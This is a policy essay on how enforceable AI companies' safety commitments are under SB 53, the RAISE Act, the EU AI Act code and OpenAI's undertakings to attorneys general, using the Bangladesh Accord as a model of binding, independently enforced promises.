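Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not define a good reason or require the attorney general to approve the change. It therefore discourages a company from breaching its framework but does little to discourage it from openly changing it. Because changing the framework is the easiest way out of a commitment, the law mostly encourages a company to do so before it releases a model that the old version would have stopped.

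A company can also keep a promise out of the legally required document. Anthropic (2026) lists its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, beside a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A prosecutor could argue that both documents are frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, wherever a company makes them. But if courts accept the separation, a company can limit the required document to promises it is sure of keeping and put its more ambitious ones in the voluntary document.

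The law may discourage firm promises, because a company risks a fine by writing "we will not release a model until an outside reviewer approves it" but risks almost nothing by writing "we may consult outside reviewers." Minimum standards would prevent this, because a company could then reduce its legal risk only by complying with them.

#### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's SB 53. The final law gives companies 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

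Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Under SB 53, a prosecutor has few ways of learning that a company has ignored its own framework, and audits could solve that problem. But if auditors still judge a company against its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass. California also passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, though rules about auditors don't by themselves oblige a company to act on an audit.

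The European Union's approach makes it harder for companies to go back on their commitments. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to health, safety or society. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show how they will comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

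Under that chapter, a signatory sets criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead only if the model meets them. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. A company may leave the code, but it must then satisfy the European Commission that it is meeting its duties another way. The Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

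These powers come closest to supplying what the American promises lack, because they let an official decide that a company's risk is too high even if the company disagrees. But the AI Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a developer in California that keeps a dangerous model for its own researchers.

### Promises made to someone who can enforce them

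A company can also make its promise to a party that has the power and a reason to enforce it. OpenAI did so in October 2025, when it wanted to restructure its business to raise money more easily. OpenAI had begun as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities and could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted conditions.

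The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including stopping the release of a model. On safety questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI also agreed to give notice of important changes to its governance.

The committee, which will receive Transluce's full findings, could therefore stop a release because of them. If OpenAI abolished the committee or told it to put profit first, an attorney general could take the company to court. But the committee has no specific duty to stop a release when an evaluator finds a serious fault. An attorney general would find it much harder to challenge a decision that the committee had considered carefully but got wrong.

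The method is also hard to copy. The two attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI was a charity that wanted something from them, whereas Google and Meta were never charities. A government could obtain similar promises when a company wants a large contract or permission to build a data centre, but each promise would reflect whatever the official negotiating it cared about.

#### The Bangladesh Accord

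Clothing companies made a stronger agreement after Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors working for Western brands had inspected some of the factories not long before, but had not checked whether the building was structurally sound. Within weeks of the collapse, brands and two international trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 200 brands eventually joined.

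It worked as follows:

1. The brands paid into a common fund according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.
2. The fund paid for independent engineers, led by a chief safety inspector, to examine more than 1,600 factories.
3. The Accord published the results, with a timetable for repairs at each factory.
4. The brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs. If a factory refused to make them, the brands had to stop buying from it.
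5. If a union believed that a brand was not doing its part, it could take the brand to arbitration, and ask a court in the brand's own country to enforce the result.

By 2021, factories had fixed more than 90 percent of the faults found in the first inspections, according to the Accord's own count. The unions also used their power to enforce the Accord, taking two brands to arbitration in 2016. Both settled, and one paid $2.3 million, mostly towards repairs at more than 150 factories.

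This Accord had almost everything that the White House Accord lacks. The brands did not each choose and pay their own inspector, the public could read the findings, a failed inspection had a stated consequence, and someone outside the industry could enforce the agreement. The brands had also signed for five years, so they could leave only by declining to renew when the term ended.

The brands promised to be strict with their suppliers and could usually buy shirts from another factory, whereas an AI company would be promising to stop selling its own best product. Engineers also know far more about what makes a building collapse than anyone knows about what makes a model dangerous.

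Even so, AI companies could use the same legal form. They could sign a fixed-term contract with an independent foundation, agree to withhold any model with an unresolved serious finding, and let the foundation take them to arbitration. The foundation would need funding that the companies couldn't cut off, and a reason to use its power. The unions in Bangladesh had a reason because their members worked in the factories. No organisation similarly represents the people whom a dangerous model might harm, so a government or public body might have to enforce the contract. The contract would also have to comply with antitrust law.

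The table compares the cost of breaking a promise with the cost of openly withdrawing it under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Cost of a breach | Cost of an open reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deception law | FTC; state attorneys general under similar state laws | A court order or settlement, and large fines for violating it; some states can also fine a first offence | Usually none, if the company stops making the old claim |
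| US securities law | SEC; shareholders | Damages or penalties if investors were misled | Usually none, if the company tells investors |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Publishing a new framework, with reasons |
| EU AI Act and code | European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model | The company must still satisfy the law in another way |
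| OpenAI's 2025 undertakings | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | A court case | Notice to the attorneys general, who may object |
| Bangladesh Accord | Trade unions, through arbitration | An award that courts can enforce | Not possible until the term ends |

### Do promises lead to laws or prevent them?

Karnofsky hoped that governments would copy companies' promises into law, and to some extent they have. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code all rely on safety frameworks, which companies had invented only a few years earlier. Legislators could read real examples, and companies that had already published a framework could hardly argue that writing one was impossible.

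American laws have mostly copied commitments that companies had already accepted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, passed the following year, contained neither rule, and New York also dropped its proposed ban on deploying dangerous models. This is probably due more to the companies' lobbying than to their promises, although the promises made it easier to argue that strict rules were unnecessary.

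A company can gain from making a promise even if its only aim is to avoid a law. Suppose a law would cost it $100 million and has a 50 percent chance of passing. The company's expected cost is then $50 million. If a voluntary programme costs $20 million and cuts the chance to 20 percent, the expected cost falls to $40 million ($20 million for the programme plus 20 percent of $100 million).

Without the programme, the public can expect 50 percent of the protection the law would bring. With it, the public has a 20 percent chance of full protection and an 80 percent chance of getting only what the programme provides. The public is better off with the programme only if it provides more than 37.5 percent as much protection as the law, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. If the company drops the programme once legislators have lost interest, the public is left with only a 20 percent chance of being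 protected. A promise that is easy to reverse is therefore a poor substitute for a law, even if it protects the public well while it is in force.

A company's attitude to regulation can change. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that it asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. By then OpenAI was already paying for stricter safeguards, so it had more to gain from a law that imposed similar costs on its rivals. A company that keeps its promises may come to support regulation for the same reason.

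The White House Accord could lead to more enforceable duties for AI companies or fewer. The signatories wrote that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time", but Trump presented it as a way for companies to police themselves. The administration has also repeatedly tried to prevent states from regulating AI, as the California Attorney General complained in October. If Congress made the Accord law as written, companies would have to hire auditors, but they could still release a model that failed an audit. If the same law overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, some companies might have fewer enforceable duties than before.

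In September a bipartisan group of state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers. One bill already before Congress was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a year earlier. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them, but not to pass the tests. Developers that refused to take part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

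Officials and companies were still working from the voluntary Accord when they met on 3 December to set dates for hiring auditors. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, three days after the auditors are due to be in place, and any bill that has not become law by then will lapse.
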